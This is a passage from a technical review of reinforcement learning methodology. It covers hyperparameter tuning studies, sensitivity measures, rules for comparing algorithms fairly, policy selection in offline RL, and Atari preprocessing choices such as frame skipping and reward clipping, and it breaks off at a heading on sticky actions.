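| Random search | 1 | 78 | 137 | 89 | 168 |
| Random search | 3 | 88 | 99 | 151 | 159 |
| DEHB | 1 | 71 | 341 | 112 | 151 |
| DEHB | 3 | 76 | 381 | 125 | 145 |
| PB2 | 1 | 305 | 354 | 78 | 841 |
| PB2 | 3 | 301 | 411 | 133 | 171 |

On the tuning seeds, DEHB looked like the best tuner for Acrobot, but on fresh seeds its configurations mostly failed and random search was clearly the best. PB2 had the best Pendulum score on the tuning seeds and by far the worst on fresh ones. Tuning with three seeds per configuration narrowed the gap between tuning and fresh-seed results in several cases, but not for DEHB on Acrobot. With five seeds, the fresh-seed costs on Pendulum rose again, to between 350 and 661. Eimer and colleagues think that averaging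 over more seeds makes the search harder. The spread between repeats was about as large as those costs, so chance is also a plausible explanation.

#### Does automated search beat grid search?

The study's best-known claim comes from a larger experiment. In their own summary, *Hyperparameter Tuning in Reinforcement Learning is Easy, Actually*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu report outperforming grid search with less than 10 percent of the budget. They tuned PPO on three Brax robots and IDAAC, a relative of PPO, on three Procgen games, which generate new levels as the agent plays. Their largest budget was 64 full runs, compared with 810 in the original grid search for IDAAC.

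Every tuner scored its configurations on five seeds, and ten new seeds provided the final test. These are the average returns with the 64-run budget (higher is better):

| Settings | Ant | HalfCheetah | Humanoid | Bigfish | Climber | Plunder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, hand-tuned | 3448 | 6904 | 3235 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 11.8 |
| DEHB, tuning seeds | 7170 | 8202 | 4338 | 11.5 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
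| DEHB, fresh seeds | 4696 | 8039 | 5205 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| Random search, tuning seeds | 6344 | 7891 | 2932 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Random search, fresh seeds | 669 | 950 | 325 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.6 |

DEHB clearly led on the three robots, but nobody knows how much tuning went into the published Brax settings, so those results can't be used to compare tuning budgets. The comparison with 810 runs depends on the three Procgen games, and the hand-tuned settings had the higher average on two of them, Climber and Plunder. DEHB came out ahead because the study compared ranks and counted any method within one standard deviation of the best as tied for first. This rule gave DEHB a tie on both of those games. On Bigfish, DEHB scored 9.4 ± 2.5, so the cutoff for a tie was 6.9, and the hand-tuned settings fell just short at 6.8.

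The saving may also be smaller than it looks. If a "run" in the budget means one configuration trained on five seeds, 64 runs amount to 320 trainings. That would be about 40 percent of the grid search's 810, unless the grid search also used several seeds.

DEHB appears to have roughly matched a compute-heavy grid search on three games. This result doesn't extend to automated search in general, because random search, PB2 and BGT (a population method with restarts) all had lower averages than the hand-tuned settings on all three games. With 16 runs, PB2's best Bigfish score fell from 26.1 to 3.4 on fresh seeds.

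### A later test on more tasks

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with grid search, but *ARLBench* (Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues, 2024; revised March 2026), a benchmark for tuners, provides a broader test. It compared random search, PBT, and the Bayesian tuner SMAC with and without Hyperband. Each tuner had a budget of 32 full runs, with three seeds per configuration. The test used 21 tasks for PPO, 13 for DQN and 8 for SAC, including Atari games, robots and grid worlds.

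On DQN, both SMAC versions did better than random search and PBT. On SAC, random search was about as good as SMAC, and on PPO no tuner was clearly better than the others. PBT was the weakest overall, as it had been in earlier work. These results come from at most five repeats per tuner, which Becktepe and colleagues consider enough only for preliminary conclusions. They still noted how close random search came to SMAC, since it usually performs worse in ordinary supervised learning.

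One possible reason is that scores vary less smoothly than the 2023 sweeps suggested. For DQN on CartPole, configurations with high returns lay right beside ones that almost failed, even after averaging over ten seeds. A model that predicts a configuration's score from its neighbors is of little use there. Eimer and Lindauer, who had called tuning "easy, actually", co-wrote the paper, which concludes that common tuning packages will not be enough for all reinforcement learning tasks.

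Becktepe and colleagues also wanted to reduce the compute such tests need. They ran 256 configurations with ten seeds each on every task, then looked for the small subset of tasks that best predicted a configuration's average rank over the whole set. Five of the 21 PPO tasks gave a correlation of 0.95, and four of the eight SAC tasks gave 0.94. The full average includes the chosen tasks, so part of that agreement is automatic, especially for SAC. Together, the smaller subsets and faster code cut the time to test a tuner on all three algorithms from about 8,200 GPU-hours to 937.

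### Measuring how much tuning an algorithm needs

The tuner studies compare methods of searching for good settings, whereas Adkins and colleagues examine how much an algorithm depends on tuning in the first place. Their experiment with PPO and its six normalization variants, described earlier, uses two measures.

Both start from a score Γ(h, e) for configuration h on task e. It is the average return over training, rescaled so that the 5th percentile of all results on the task is 0 and the 95th is 1. Because it averages over the whole of training, it rewards fast learning as well as a good final policy. The formula for hyperparameter sensitivity, defined earlier, is

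Φ = meanₑ [ maxₕ Γ(h, e) ] − maxₕ [ meanₑ Γ(h, e) ]

Effective hyperparameter dimensionality is the smallest number of hyperparameters that a researcher must tune separately for each task to reach 95 percent of the first term in that formula. Let h\* be the best single configuration and n the number of hyperparameters. Then

d = n − (the most hyperparameters that can stay at their h\* values on every task)

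subject to the average score still reaching 95 percent of the fully tuned average. An invented algorithm with two hyperparameters shows how the measures work:

| Learning rate | Exploration bonus | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | small | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| low | large | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| high | small | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| high | large | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Tuning for each task gives scores of 1.00 and 0.90, an average of 0.95. The best single configuration, in the first row, averages 0.73, so the sensitivity is 0.22. Tuning only the learning rate, with the exploration bonus kept small, gives 0.96 and 0.88. Their average of 0.92 exceeds the target of 0.9025 (95 percent of 0.95), so the effective dimensionality is 1. Tuning only the bonus gives 0.75, which misses the target, so the learning rate is the setting to tune.

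In the real experiment, advantage normalization raised both the score and the sensitivity to hyperparameters. The score rose more than the sensitivity for the per-minibatch version, but less for two versions that divide advantages by a range of recent returns (percentile scaling). These two versions had similar sensitivities, but one got closer to its peak when the researcher tuned only one or two hyperparameters, a difference that appears only in the dimensionality analysis. Compressing the value network's targets with a logarithm lowered performance.

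These figures come from five similar robot tasks and one grid. Dropping any one task left the variants in mostly the same positions relative to PPO. The grid is a bigger worry because neighboring learning rates differed by a factor of ten. A configuration that suits all five tasks could lie between the grid points, in which case the sensitivity estimate would be too high. A researcher could also make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding easy tasks on which every configuration does well.

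### Which settings carry over

Researchers often reuse a configuration tuned for one purpose in another experiment. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues tested how well this works in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024). They varied 12 hyperparameters of two agents on 26 Atari games, with five seeds and two training lengths, for a total of about 108,000 runs. The agents were DER, which is Rainbow with settings for short training, and DrQ(ε), a version of DQN.

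Their score measures how far the rank of each value of a hyperparameter moves between situations. For example, three batch sizes might rank first, second and third on one game, and third, second and first on another. The ranks move by 2, 0 and 2 places out of a possible 2, so the score is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. A score of 0 means the order never changes. Values whose results overlap within a standard deviation share a rank, which limits the effect of noise. However, five seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

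Good settings for one agent were mostly good for the other, but this was an easy test because both descend from DQN. Settings transferred poorly from 100,000 agent steps to 40 million game frames. Adam's epsilon, a small constant in the optimizer that is supposed only to prevent division by zero, was one of the two settings that most needed retuning. Settings transferred worst between games. Batch sizes ranked in nearly opposite order on Kangaroo and Gopher.

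Researchers often tune on three to five Atari games and then report results on the full suite. If the best settings differ this much between games, the score depends partly on which games they tuned on.

### One configuration for every task

Patterson and colleagues propose a benchmark that makes this dependence part of the test. (Their paper is the published version of the benchmark study that measured the loss from noisy tuning.) It has four steps:

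1. Train every configuration on every task, with as few as three seeds.
2. Replace each return by the share of all runs on that task, by any algorithm, that did worse.
3. Average over tasks and keep the single best configuration of each algorithm.
4. Retrain only those configurations, with many new seeds.

They tried it on six small control tasks with four algorithms: DQN, a variant of DQN with a different loss, and two older methods without neural networks. They ran every combination 250 times and drew from these runs to simulate 10,000 papers. With only three seeds per configuration for tuning, all 10,000 ranked the four algorithms in the same order. When simulated papers instead tuned for each task separately with three seeds, the order was wrong 47 percent of the time on Acrobot and 54 percent of the time on a grid task called Cliff World. With 30 seeds, it was still wrong 22 percent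 of the time on Acrobot.

The contrast is smaller than it seems, because the benchmark gives one ranking for all six tasks together, after a final evaluation with 250 seeds, while the error rates are for single tasks. Patterson and colleagues say that the benchmark's results for single tasks are less consistent. The perfect agreement also holds only for these six tasks. When simulated researchers tuned on two randomly chosen tasks with three seeds and evaluated on all six, they found the right order only about 40 percent of the time. Unlucky seeds are therefore unlikely to change the benchmark's ranking, but an unrepresentative choice of tasks could.

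Using one hyperparameter configuration across several tasks can expose failures that tuning separately for each task hides. A variant of DQN looked reliable on all six tasks when it was tuned for each one. With a single configuration for all six, it did worse than random actions in Cliff World and in a lunar landing task.

DDPG originally used noise that drifts smoothly from step to step. A larger trial compared this with independent noise on 28 simulated control tasks, using one configuration per version and 30 final runs per task. The average scores did not differ meaningfully.

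### What counts as a fair comparison

Researchers disagree about how much to tune each algorithm before comparing them. They may use the best settings for each algorithm on each task, use one configuration per algorithm across all tasks, or give every algorithm the same tuning budget.

The argument for tuning each task separately is that an engineer with one robot would do the same. Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that no single configuration will ever perform well across all environments, so requiring one may lead to rejecting algorithms for a weakness they all share. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* advises against aggregate scores because sensitivity to hyperparameters casts doubt on any overall ranking. But separate tuning needs many seeds to be reliable, and it favors algorithms with more settings to adjust.

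Patterson and colleagues defend using a single configuration because they want algorithms that work on new problems without another hyperparameter search. This approach also takes fewer runs. They acknowledge that a group with more computing power can still gain an advantage by tuning its own algorithm more heavily.

Eimer and colleagues recommend giving each algorithm the same tuning budget, using the same ranges for shared hyperparameters, and reporting final scores on seeds not used for tuning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also recommends comparable computing power, network capacity and code quality. Choosing the budget is difficult because one that is ample for three hyperparameters may be far too small for fourteen.

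The choice of rule can change which algorithm ranks first. Suppose two invented algorithms, Steady and Picky, are run on two tasks without noise. Half of Steady's configurations score 0.8 on both tasks, and the other half score 0.6 on both. A tenth of Picky's configurations score 1.0 on the first task, and a different tenth score 1.0 on the second. All of Picky's other scores are 0.4.

| Rule | Steady | Picky | Winner |
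|---|---|---|---|
| Best configuration for each task | 0.80 | 1.00 | Picky |
| Best single configuration | 0.80 | 0.70 | Steady |
| 5 random tries per task | 0.79 | 0.65 | Steady |
| 20 random tries per task | 0.80 | 0.93 | Picky |

Picky overtakes Steady at 11 tries, so a paper that reports only the 20-try result would be accurate but would mislead a reader who can run only five.

The ranking of algorithms can depend on whether each is tuned separately for each task or must use one configuration for all of them. In data from Adkins and colleagues, PPO with percentile scaling beats plain PPO under per-task tuning, but plain PPO has the higher average with a single configuration, because percentile scaling raised hyperparameter sensitivity by more than it raised the score. Per-minibatch normalization beats plain PPO under both rules, which makes it the safer recommendation. The two rules can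 also produce the same ranking, as they did for the four algorithms in an example from Patterson and colleagues.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues recount how retuning reversed a published result on the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows only 100,000 actions per game. The inventors of an algorithm called SiMPLe introduced the benchmark in 2019 and showed that SiMPLe beat Rainbow on it. Rainbow's settings, however, came from training runs of 200 million frames. Another group retuned Rainbow for the short runs, called the result DER, and beat SiMPLe with it.

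A stated tuning budget is the easiest of the three rules to defend because readers can compare it with their own. Reporting results at several budgets, as some offline studies do, also shows where the ranking of algorithms changes. A stated budget still leaves out any tuning done on an algorithm before the comparison began. For example, Rainbow's default settings came from a great deal of earlier work, but they were wrong for runs of 100,000 actions.

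## Hyperparameter sweeps on fixed datasets

Offline reinforcement learning trains agents on recorded data. It is meant for areas such as robotics, self-driving cars and health care, where trying out an unproven policy may be dangerous or expensive. Tuning hyperparameters by running each trained agent in a live environment, as is done in online learning, defeats that purpose. Most papers nevertheless choose hyperparameters by running the trained policies in a simulator and keeping the best one.

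### Tests that the method is meant to avoid

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, objected early on that tuning hyperparameters by testing policies in the environment breaks the offline assumption. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, give the example of CQL (conservative Q-learning), a popular algorithm that lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the dataset. Its inventors built it on online algorithms already tuned for the same environments, then chose the step size by testing the trained policies in those environments.

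*Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) notes that many benchmarks still report the best configuration for each dataset separately, and calls this overly optimistic. The paper instead uses one configuration for each family of tasks, taken from earlier algorithms. This avoids new tests, but if the earlier researchers found those values by testing in the environment, the results still depend on those tests.

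Researchers can't fix this by holding out some of the data. A held-out episode records what happened after the old policy's actions, and a new policy may act differently from the first step. Held-out data works for image classifiers because an image's correct label doesn't depend on which classifier is being tested.

When a published score depends on online tuning, a user who can't test policies before deployment won't be able to find the configuration that produced it. Papers also rarely state how many policies were tested, or for how long, so two scores in one table may come from very different amounts of testing.

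### Counting the policies tested

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, proposed reporting performance as a function of how many policies the user can test. They reanalyzed another group's released results for the Hopper robot. The table shows the expected return of the best policy when the user tests a random selection of the trained policies. CRR and BREMEN are also offline algorithms.

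| Algorithm | Configurations trained | 1 policy tested | 2 tested | 4 tested | 8 tested | All tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3 | 1794 | 2057 | – | – | 2179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1773 | 1954 | 2161 | 2391 | 2832 |
| CRR | 12 | 1013 | 1339 | 1545 | 1636 | 1668 |
| BREMEN | 12 | 883 | 1148 | 1439 | 1691 | 1795 |

A conventional paper would report only the last column, where CQL is far ahead. With four or fewer tests, simply imitating the data does slightly better than CQL. The ranking of CRR and BREMEN also reverses between four and eight tests.

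The calculation needs only one sweep. Sort the returns of the N trained policies from lowest to highest, V₁ to V_N. The expected best of b random picks is then

Σᵢ Vᵢ × [(i/N)ᵇ − ((i − 1)/N)ᵇ]

The bracket is the probability that policy i is the best of b picks made with replacement. For three policies with returns of 10, 20 and 60, the expected return of one pick is 30. For two picks, the brackets are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, so the expected best return is about 41.

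The algorithm with the larger grid also has an advantage in the last column, since CQL had 30 configurations and behaviour cloning only three. On one task, the algorithm MOPO overtook CRR and BREMEN only because it had twice as many configurations. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov therefore ran their own comparison with equal search budgets, on simulated energy management, stock trading and industrial control. Behaviour cloning was again competitive with CQL and a third algorithm, TD3+BC, when the user could test only a few policies.

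They measure their budget in policies rather than episodes and assume that each test reveals a policy's true average. In their own experiments, they averaged each policy's results over 100 episodes, which may be far more than a hospital or a robot laboratory can run. They also acknowledge that reporting the best of several policies ignores the harm the worst might do during its test.

### Counting the episodes

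Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, measure the budget in single episodes. They begin by separating four situations that papers tend to mix together:

- The user trains one policy and deploys it with no test at all.
- The user trains several policies and tests them before choosing one to deploy.
- The user deploys a policy and may switch to another, depending on how each performs.
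- The user deploys one policy and continues to train it on new data.

Many papers present their work as the first situation but obtain their scores in the second. Jackson and colleagues designed their protocol for the second and made the amount of testing explicit. They define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter. Under this definition, a researcher who changes a range for every dataset proposes a new method each time.

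The protocol works as follows:

1. Fix the hyperparameter ranges and use them for every dataset.
2. Draw configurations at random from those ranges and train one policy with each. The published comparison used 20 policies per algorithm and dataset.
3. Run every policy for a large number of episodes and store the individual returns. Their average serves as the policy's true performance.
4. Draw eight of the 20 policies and simulate a user who has to choose among them. Each time the user tests a policy, the program draws one of its stored returns.
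5. After each test, find the policy that looks best so far and record its true performance.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times (500 in the paper) and plot the average true performance against the number of episodes spent.

The simulated user follows a bandit algorithm, named after the slot machines that gamblers call one-armed bandits. It has to divide a limited number of plays between machines with unknown payouts. The version here, called upper confidence bound (UCB), always plays the option with the highest value of

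average return so far + bonus

In the standard form, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of plays and n is the number of plays of this option. An option with few plays has a large bonus, so the algorithm tries every option once and then concentrates on those that might still be best.

The resulting curve shows the score a user can expect after 5, 50 or 500 test episodes. Papers usually report the score at the right-hand end of the curve, where testing is unlimited.

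#### Policies that mislead a short test

Some of the curves in Jackson and colleagues dip before they rise, meaning that more testing at first leads to worse choices. The cause is what they call distractor policies, which have a mediocre average return but occasionally a very high one.

Suppose six of the eight policies return 70 in every episode. The other two are distractors that return 100 in 40 percent of episodes and 20 in the rest, for an average of 52. The user tests the policies in random order. For simplicity, assume each policy gets the same number of episodes.

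| Episodes spent | Chance of choosing a distractor | Expected true return of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 65.5 |
| 4 | 37% | 63.4 |
| 8 (one per policy) | 64% | 58.5 |
| 16 (two per policy) | 29% | 64.7 |
| 40 (five per policy) | 17% | 67.0 |

After one episode, the user has tested only one policy, which is a distractor a quarter of the time. After eight, either distractor could have scored a lucky 100, which beats every reliable policy. A user who chooses a distractor needs repeat tests to discover the mistake, and after 16 episodes the user is still slightly worse off than after one. A bandit algorithm recovers faster than dividing episodes equally among the policies, because it uses its next episodes to retest whichever policy looks best.

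Jackson and colleagues found a cluster of such policies among those trained on a Hopper dataset with ReBRAC, an algorithm that penalizes actions that differ from those in the data. In their simulation, the bandit became steadily more likely to prefer a distractor while it was trying each policy for the first time. The dip was deeper when the user had more policies to choose from. Training more candidates can therefore hurt a user who can run only a few episodes.

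#### What the budget curves showed

Jackson and colleagues compared ten existing algorithms on nine D4RL datasets, covering simulated runners, a robot hand, a kitchen and mazes. None did well on every dataset. ReBRAC ranked first at one or more testing budgets on five datasets, and IQL (implicit Q-learning), which learns values only from actions that occur in the data, did so on four.

MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, three algorithms that learn a simulator from the data and train inside it, never ranked above sixth or beat behaviour cloning at any budget on datasets outside the running tasks. The papers that introduced them had tested them only on running tasks.

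The team used the curves to design a new algorithm, TD3-AWR, which combines parts of ReBRAC and IQL. Its curve lay above ReBRAC's at every budget on six of the nine datasets and above IQL's on seven. But the team chose which algorithms to combine after seeing results on the same nine datasets, so the improvement needs to be confirmed on others.

The protocol has two limitations. First, the 500 repetitions draw on the same 20 trained policies, so the confidence intervals reflect chance in the simulated user's results but not how different another 20 policies might be. Second, the hyperparameter ranges came from each algorithm's original paper, and for IQL the protocol varies two settings and fixes the rest, including the learning rate, at published values. The horizontal axis leaves out any online tests that earlier researchers used to find those ranges and values.

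### The JumpStart sweep

Omi and colleagues instead tuned heavily. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours, and released the collection as JumpStart. Half of the datasets involve continuous control (runners, robot hands, mazes and a kitchen) and half come from Atari games. Five algorithms ran on both halves and five only on continuous control. For most combinations of algorithm and dataset, they tried about 200 configurations, chosen by random search and TPE, and ran each resulting policy for 100 episodes in the simulator.

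That is around 20,000 test episodes per pair, so the study shows how well offline algorithms can perform when a user can test them almost without limit. It also shows how much the comparison changes with less tuning.

#### Tuned and published settings

On 49 continuous-control datasets, Omi and colleagues also ran several algorithms with the original authors' code and recommended settings. Where a paper gave no settings for a dataset, they used those for the most similar one. With these settings BCQ, which considers only actions close to those in the data, ranked above IQL. After tuning, IQL ranked above BCQ on both of the study's summary measures. One was the interquartile mean and the other the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from a normalised score of 1:

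optimality gap = average of max(1 − score, 0)

The reversal is good evidence that a table built from published settings can rank algorithms in the wrong order. It doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the tuned runs also used a different library, d3rlpy. For CQL, the original code and the tuned version performed about equally well on the datasets they shared.

#### Kendall's tau and the tuning budget

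To measure how closely two rankings agree, the study uses Kendall's tau. Take every pair of algorithms and check whether the two rankings put them in the same order. Then

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, exactly reversed rankings have a tau of −1, and unrelated rankings average about 0. If one ranking is A, B, C, D and the other is B, A, C, D, five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Ten algorithms form 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.6 means that the two rankings order nine pairs differently. Tau weights all pairs equally, so a swap at the top of the table lowers it only as much as one at the bottom, and two rankings with a high tau can have different winners.

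Omi and colleagues compared the ranking after a few configurations with the ranking after the full sweep. In continuous control, the best score rose quickly for the first 25 to 50 trials and slowly after that, but the ranking took longer to settle. On Atari, the ranking mostly settled within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores continued to rise.

The ranking in continuous control probably settles slowly because the algorithms' scores are so close. On the 28 MuJoCo datasets, seven of the ten algorithms had interquartile means between 1.017 and 1.035, with uncertainties of about 0.03 to 0.05 either way. With scores this close, a gain too small to notice on the score curve can move an algorithm several places in the ranking.

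The study recommends 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise, which is reasonable for finding a good policy but less so for ranking similar algorithms. Two features of the analysis also affect the curves. The best observed score rises with the number of trials partly through luck, as explained earlier for noisy maxima. And because the small searches are subsets of the full sweep, their rankings must converge on the full sweep's ranking as they grow, even if a second sweep would produce a different one.

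#### Configurations against seeds

Omi and colleagues then tested whether scores vary more between configurations or between seeds. For each pair of algorithm and dataset, they compared the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) across the sweep with the same measure across five seeds of one good configuration, at the 95th percentile of the sweep. Scores varied more between configurations in 92 percent of 731 pairs, and in 83 percent after outliers were removed. They conclude that extra seeds can't make up for a poor search.

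The conclusion is sound, but the 92 percent depends on how wide the search ranges were. For nine of the ten algorithms in continuous control, learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01, a factor of a thousand. Suppose an algorithm loses 20 points for every factor of ten between its learning rate and the best one, and seeds add noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the best value lies in the middle of that range, single runs across the sweep have a standard deviation of 10 points, twice the seed noise. If the researcher searches only within a factor of 1.8 of the best value, single runs of the same algorithm have a standard deviation of 5.2 points, hardly more than the seed noise.

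Omi and colleagues checked whether their ranges were too narrow, which would have made the best trials cluster near the edges. Trials in the top tenth were near an edge about as often as all trials, with a median difference of 0.1 percentage points. The largest difference was 4.8 points, for CQL. CQL also came last in continuous control, so its ranges may have slightly limited its performance. The check can't show whether the ranges included too many hopeless values.

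The 92 percent also needs a baseline, because each configuration ran only once and the spread across configurations therefore includes random variation between runs. If hyperparameters had no effect and the noise were normal, 200 configurations would still show more spread than five seeds in about 59 percent of pairs, because five runs tend to underestimate a standard deviation. Dividing the spread by the mean raises the figure further, since the average configuration scores lower than the good one chosen for the seeds.

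Among the top quarter of configurations, the variation was comparable to that between seeds. This is partly an effect of selection, since the top quarter of any normal distribution has half the spread of the whole. Still, the team could use little compute to score an algorithm by averaging the results of its top quarter of configurations. The continuous-control rankings based on these scores agreed well with those from the separately seeded runs, with a tau of 0.94 for the interquartile mean and 0.83 for the optimality gap.

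#### Choosing the datasets

The full continuous-control suite has 57 datasets, many more than most papers use. ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions instead of one at a time, ranked first on the full suite by both summary measures. To test whether a smaller benchmark would give the same result, Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes and counted how often another algorithm ranked first on both measures.

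| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets the figure was still about 10 percent. For comparison, the paper that introduced Decision Transformer (an algorithm that predicts actions from a desired return) used 12 continuous-control datasets. The team also searched the random subsets and found benchmarks of 10 to 12 datasets on which ACT, Decision Transformer or BCQ won by a clear margin, so an author could choose datasets that make a particular algorithm win.

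These percentages describe random subsets, but researchers usually choose whole families of datasets, which may make rankings less consistent. IQL had the highest interquartile mean on the MuJoCo datasets, BCQ on the point-mass mazes, and Decision Transformer on the robot-hand tasks. When the team grouped datasets by who or what had produced the data (people, scripts, trained agents, copies of other agents, or agents working with a planner), the rankings from different groups had an average tau of about 0.17, compared with 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes.

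A different algorithm again did best on Atari, this time behaviour cloning trained only on the better episodes. Behaviour cloning was often near the bottom of earlier leaderboards, but after tuning it also ranked around the middle in continuous control. Scores here are scaled so that 1 is the average return in the dataset, which makes a good imitator look strong. This scaling can't change the order of algorithms on a single dataset, but it does affect how much each dataset contributes to the overall score.

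### When no online test is possible

All the sweeps above score policies in a simulator. They can show which algorithm performs best after a given amount of testing, but not which configuration a user should choose with only the data. The left-hand end of a budget curve comes closest to that situation, because a user who has tested at most one configuration in effect deploys a random one.

One option is to borrow settings from other tasks. Omi and colleagues pooled the top tenth of trials from a set of training environments and took the median value of each hyperparameter, or the most common choice for non-numerical ones. They tested the resulting configurations with six algorithms on 25 environments left out of the calculation. The interquartile mean rose from 0.47 with the d3rlpy library's defaults to 0.70, compared with 0.93 after full tuning. The borrowed settings therefore gave half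 the benefit of full tuning without any trials on the new task. However, the new tasks came from the same benchmark as the old ones, and someone working with an unusual robot or a hospital's records may have no similar simulators to borrow from.

The other option is to estimate each policy's return from the data. Fitted Q-evaluation, a common technique, trains a network on the recorded steps alone to predict the future reward a policy would collect. Paine and colleagues tested it on 256 policies for each of several robot tasks. The value estimates the algorithms produced during training were too high almost everywhere, and on some humanoid tasks they were highest for the worst policies. Fitted Q-evaluation reduced the error enough for the team to call reliable offline selection "within reach". It worked best for algorithms that stay close to the recorded actions.

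Liu and colleagues are less hopeful. They prove that, in the worst case, choosing the better of two policies from data is as hard as estimating a policy's value. Suppose a task's first action is a choice between taking a fixed reward r, which ends the episode, and following a given policy. If a method always picks the better option, its choice shows whether the policy is worth more or less than r. Repeating this with different values of r narrows down the policy's value.

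The amount of data needed can therefore grow exponentially with the length of an episode. With two possible actions and 20 steps, the bound on the number of episodes contains a factor of 2¹⁹, or about 524,000. Real datasets are usually more informative than this worst case, and fitted Q-evaluation selected good policies in small control tasks where the data covered the candidate policies well. But on datasets from the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest, neither it nor the team's own method consistently beat picking a policy at random. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov had also found random selection competitive in some cases, mostly when the user could test only a few policies.

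*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison with the bandit protocol. Its method, TOReL, learns several models of the environment from the data, runs each candidate policy inside them, and selects the configuration with the highest median predicted return. Predicted and true returns had a strong, statistically significant correlation in 18 of 28 tuning problems. On four datasets, the bandit of Jackson and colleagues needed 5,000 to 36,000 online samples to find a ReBRAC policy as good as TOReL's, and on a fifth it did not find one within the budget.

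If a sample is one time step, the 16,000 samples needed on HalfCheetah amount to only 16 episodes of the usual length. A user who can run a few dozen episodes may do as well by testing the policies. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests also using such a budget to continue training the promising policies while testing them.

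TOReL also drew on earlier online work, since its candidate configurations came from the ranges that Jackson and colleagues had collected from published papers. In 10 of the 28 problems the correlation was weaker or not significant, which the team could discover only by running the policies in the simulator. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced, also had a simulator. It first chose settings by simulating the real bus line, then tried to choose them from historical records alone, and used the simulated returns to judge the result. A bus company without a simulator would have to run the chosen policy on real buses to learn how well it worked.

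## Changing the benchmark while the algorithm stays fixed

Hundal and colleagues compared PPO libraries and confirmed only one cause of the differences in results, a limit on episode length, which is part of the environment rather than PPO. A benchmark harness contains many such settings. They define the problem the agent has to solve, so researchers can change a score, and sometimes a ranking, without changing the algorithm.

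### What the wrappers do to an Atari game

Most Atari research uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which connects an agent to an emulator of the Atari console. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) reviewed how researchers used the ALE and found that they often compared scores obtained under different rules, partly because rerunning older algorithms takes a lot of computation.

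The Atari emulator produces 60 frames per second. Frame skipping repeats each chosen action for several frames, usually four, so the agent makes 15 decisions per second. This simplifies learning and speeds up training, but frame skipping is easy to apply twice by mistake. Version 5 of Gymnasium's Atari tasks already skips frames, and the experiments in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) added a wrapper that skipped them again. Each action therefore lasted 16 frames, about a quarter of a second. The paper discloses this and uses the same setting in all its Atari runs, so comparisons within it are fair. However, its scores are not comparable with those from the usual four-frame setting, and a training budget counted in agent steps covers four times as much play.

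A single frame of Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Frame stacking gives the agent its last few observations, usually four, so that it can detect motion. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* reports that changing either the frame skip or the frame stack had large effects on DQN in tests on five games with five seeds each. These results suggest that the current screen is not a complete description of the game's state, although theory papers often treat it as one, and that the preprocessing supplies some of the missing information.

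Many games give the player several lives, and a harness can end a training episode when the agent loses one life or only when the game is over. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step and discounts future rewards by 1 percent per step, so a long life is worth about 100 points at any moment. If the episode continues after a death, the agent gets a new life worth about the same, so it loses almost nothing by dying. If the episode ends at that point, the algorithm counts all later rewards as zero, so the agent loses the full 100 points.

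Ending the episode when the agent loses a life can teach it to stay alive, but Machado and colleagues cite evidence that this can also hurt performance, and they recommend using only the game-over signal. The option had a large effect in the DQN tests in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*. Dopamine and Gymnasium leave it off by default, while CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 turn it on.

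How an episode ends also affects scores. *AtariBench* (2026), a test of how well vision-language models play games, switched from full games to 30 seconds of play for every model. With full games, scores depended on whether the prompt led a model to play for points or for survival, and they varied more between runs.

Reward clipping limits each reward to between −1 and 1 during training, so that the same learning rate can work for games with very different scoring. The results table still reports the unclipped score. With clipping, a reward of 1,000 counts the same as a reward of 1 during training. If an agent can hit either two targets worth 10 points each or one worth 1,000, it will prefer the two small ones and score 980 fewer points. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* describes this problem but does not measure how much it lowers scores.

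Observation scaling subtracts a running mean and divides by a running standard deviation, so the agent's inputs depend on its history. If a robot's past velocities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a velocity of 5 stays 5. After the robot has learned to run, the mean might be 4 and the standard deviation 2, and the same velocity becomes 0.5. As noted earlier, one study of PPO found scaling crucial on most tasks and another found its effect negligible.

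### Sticky actions

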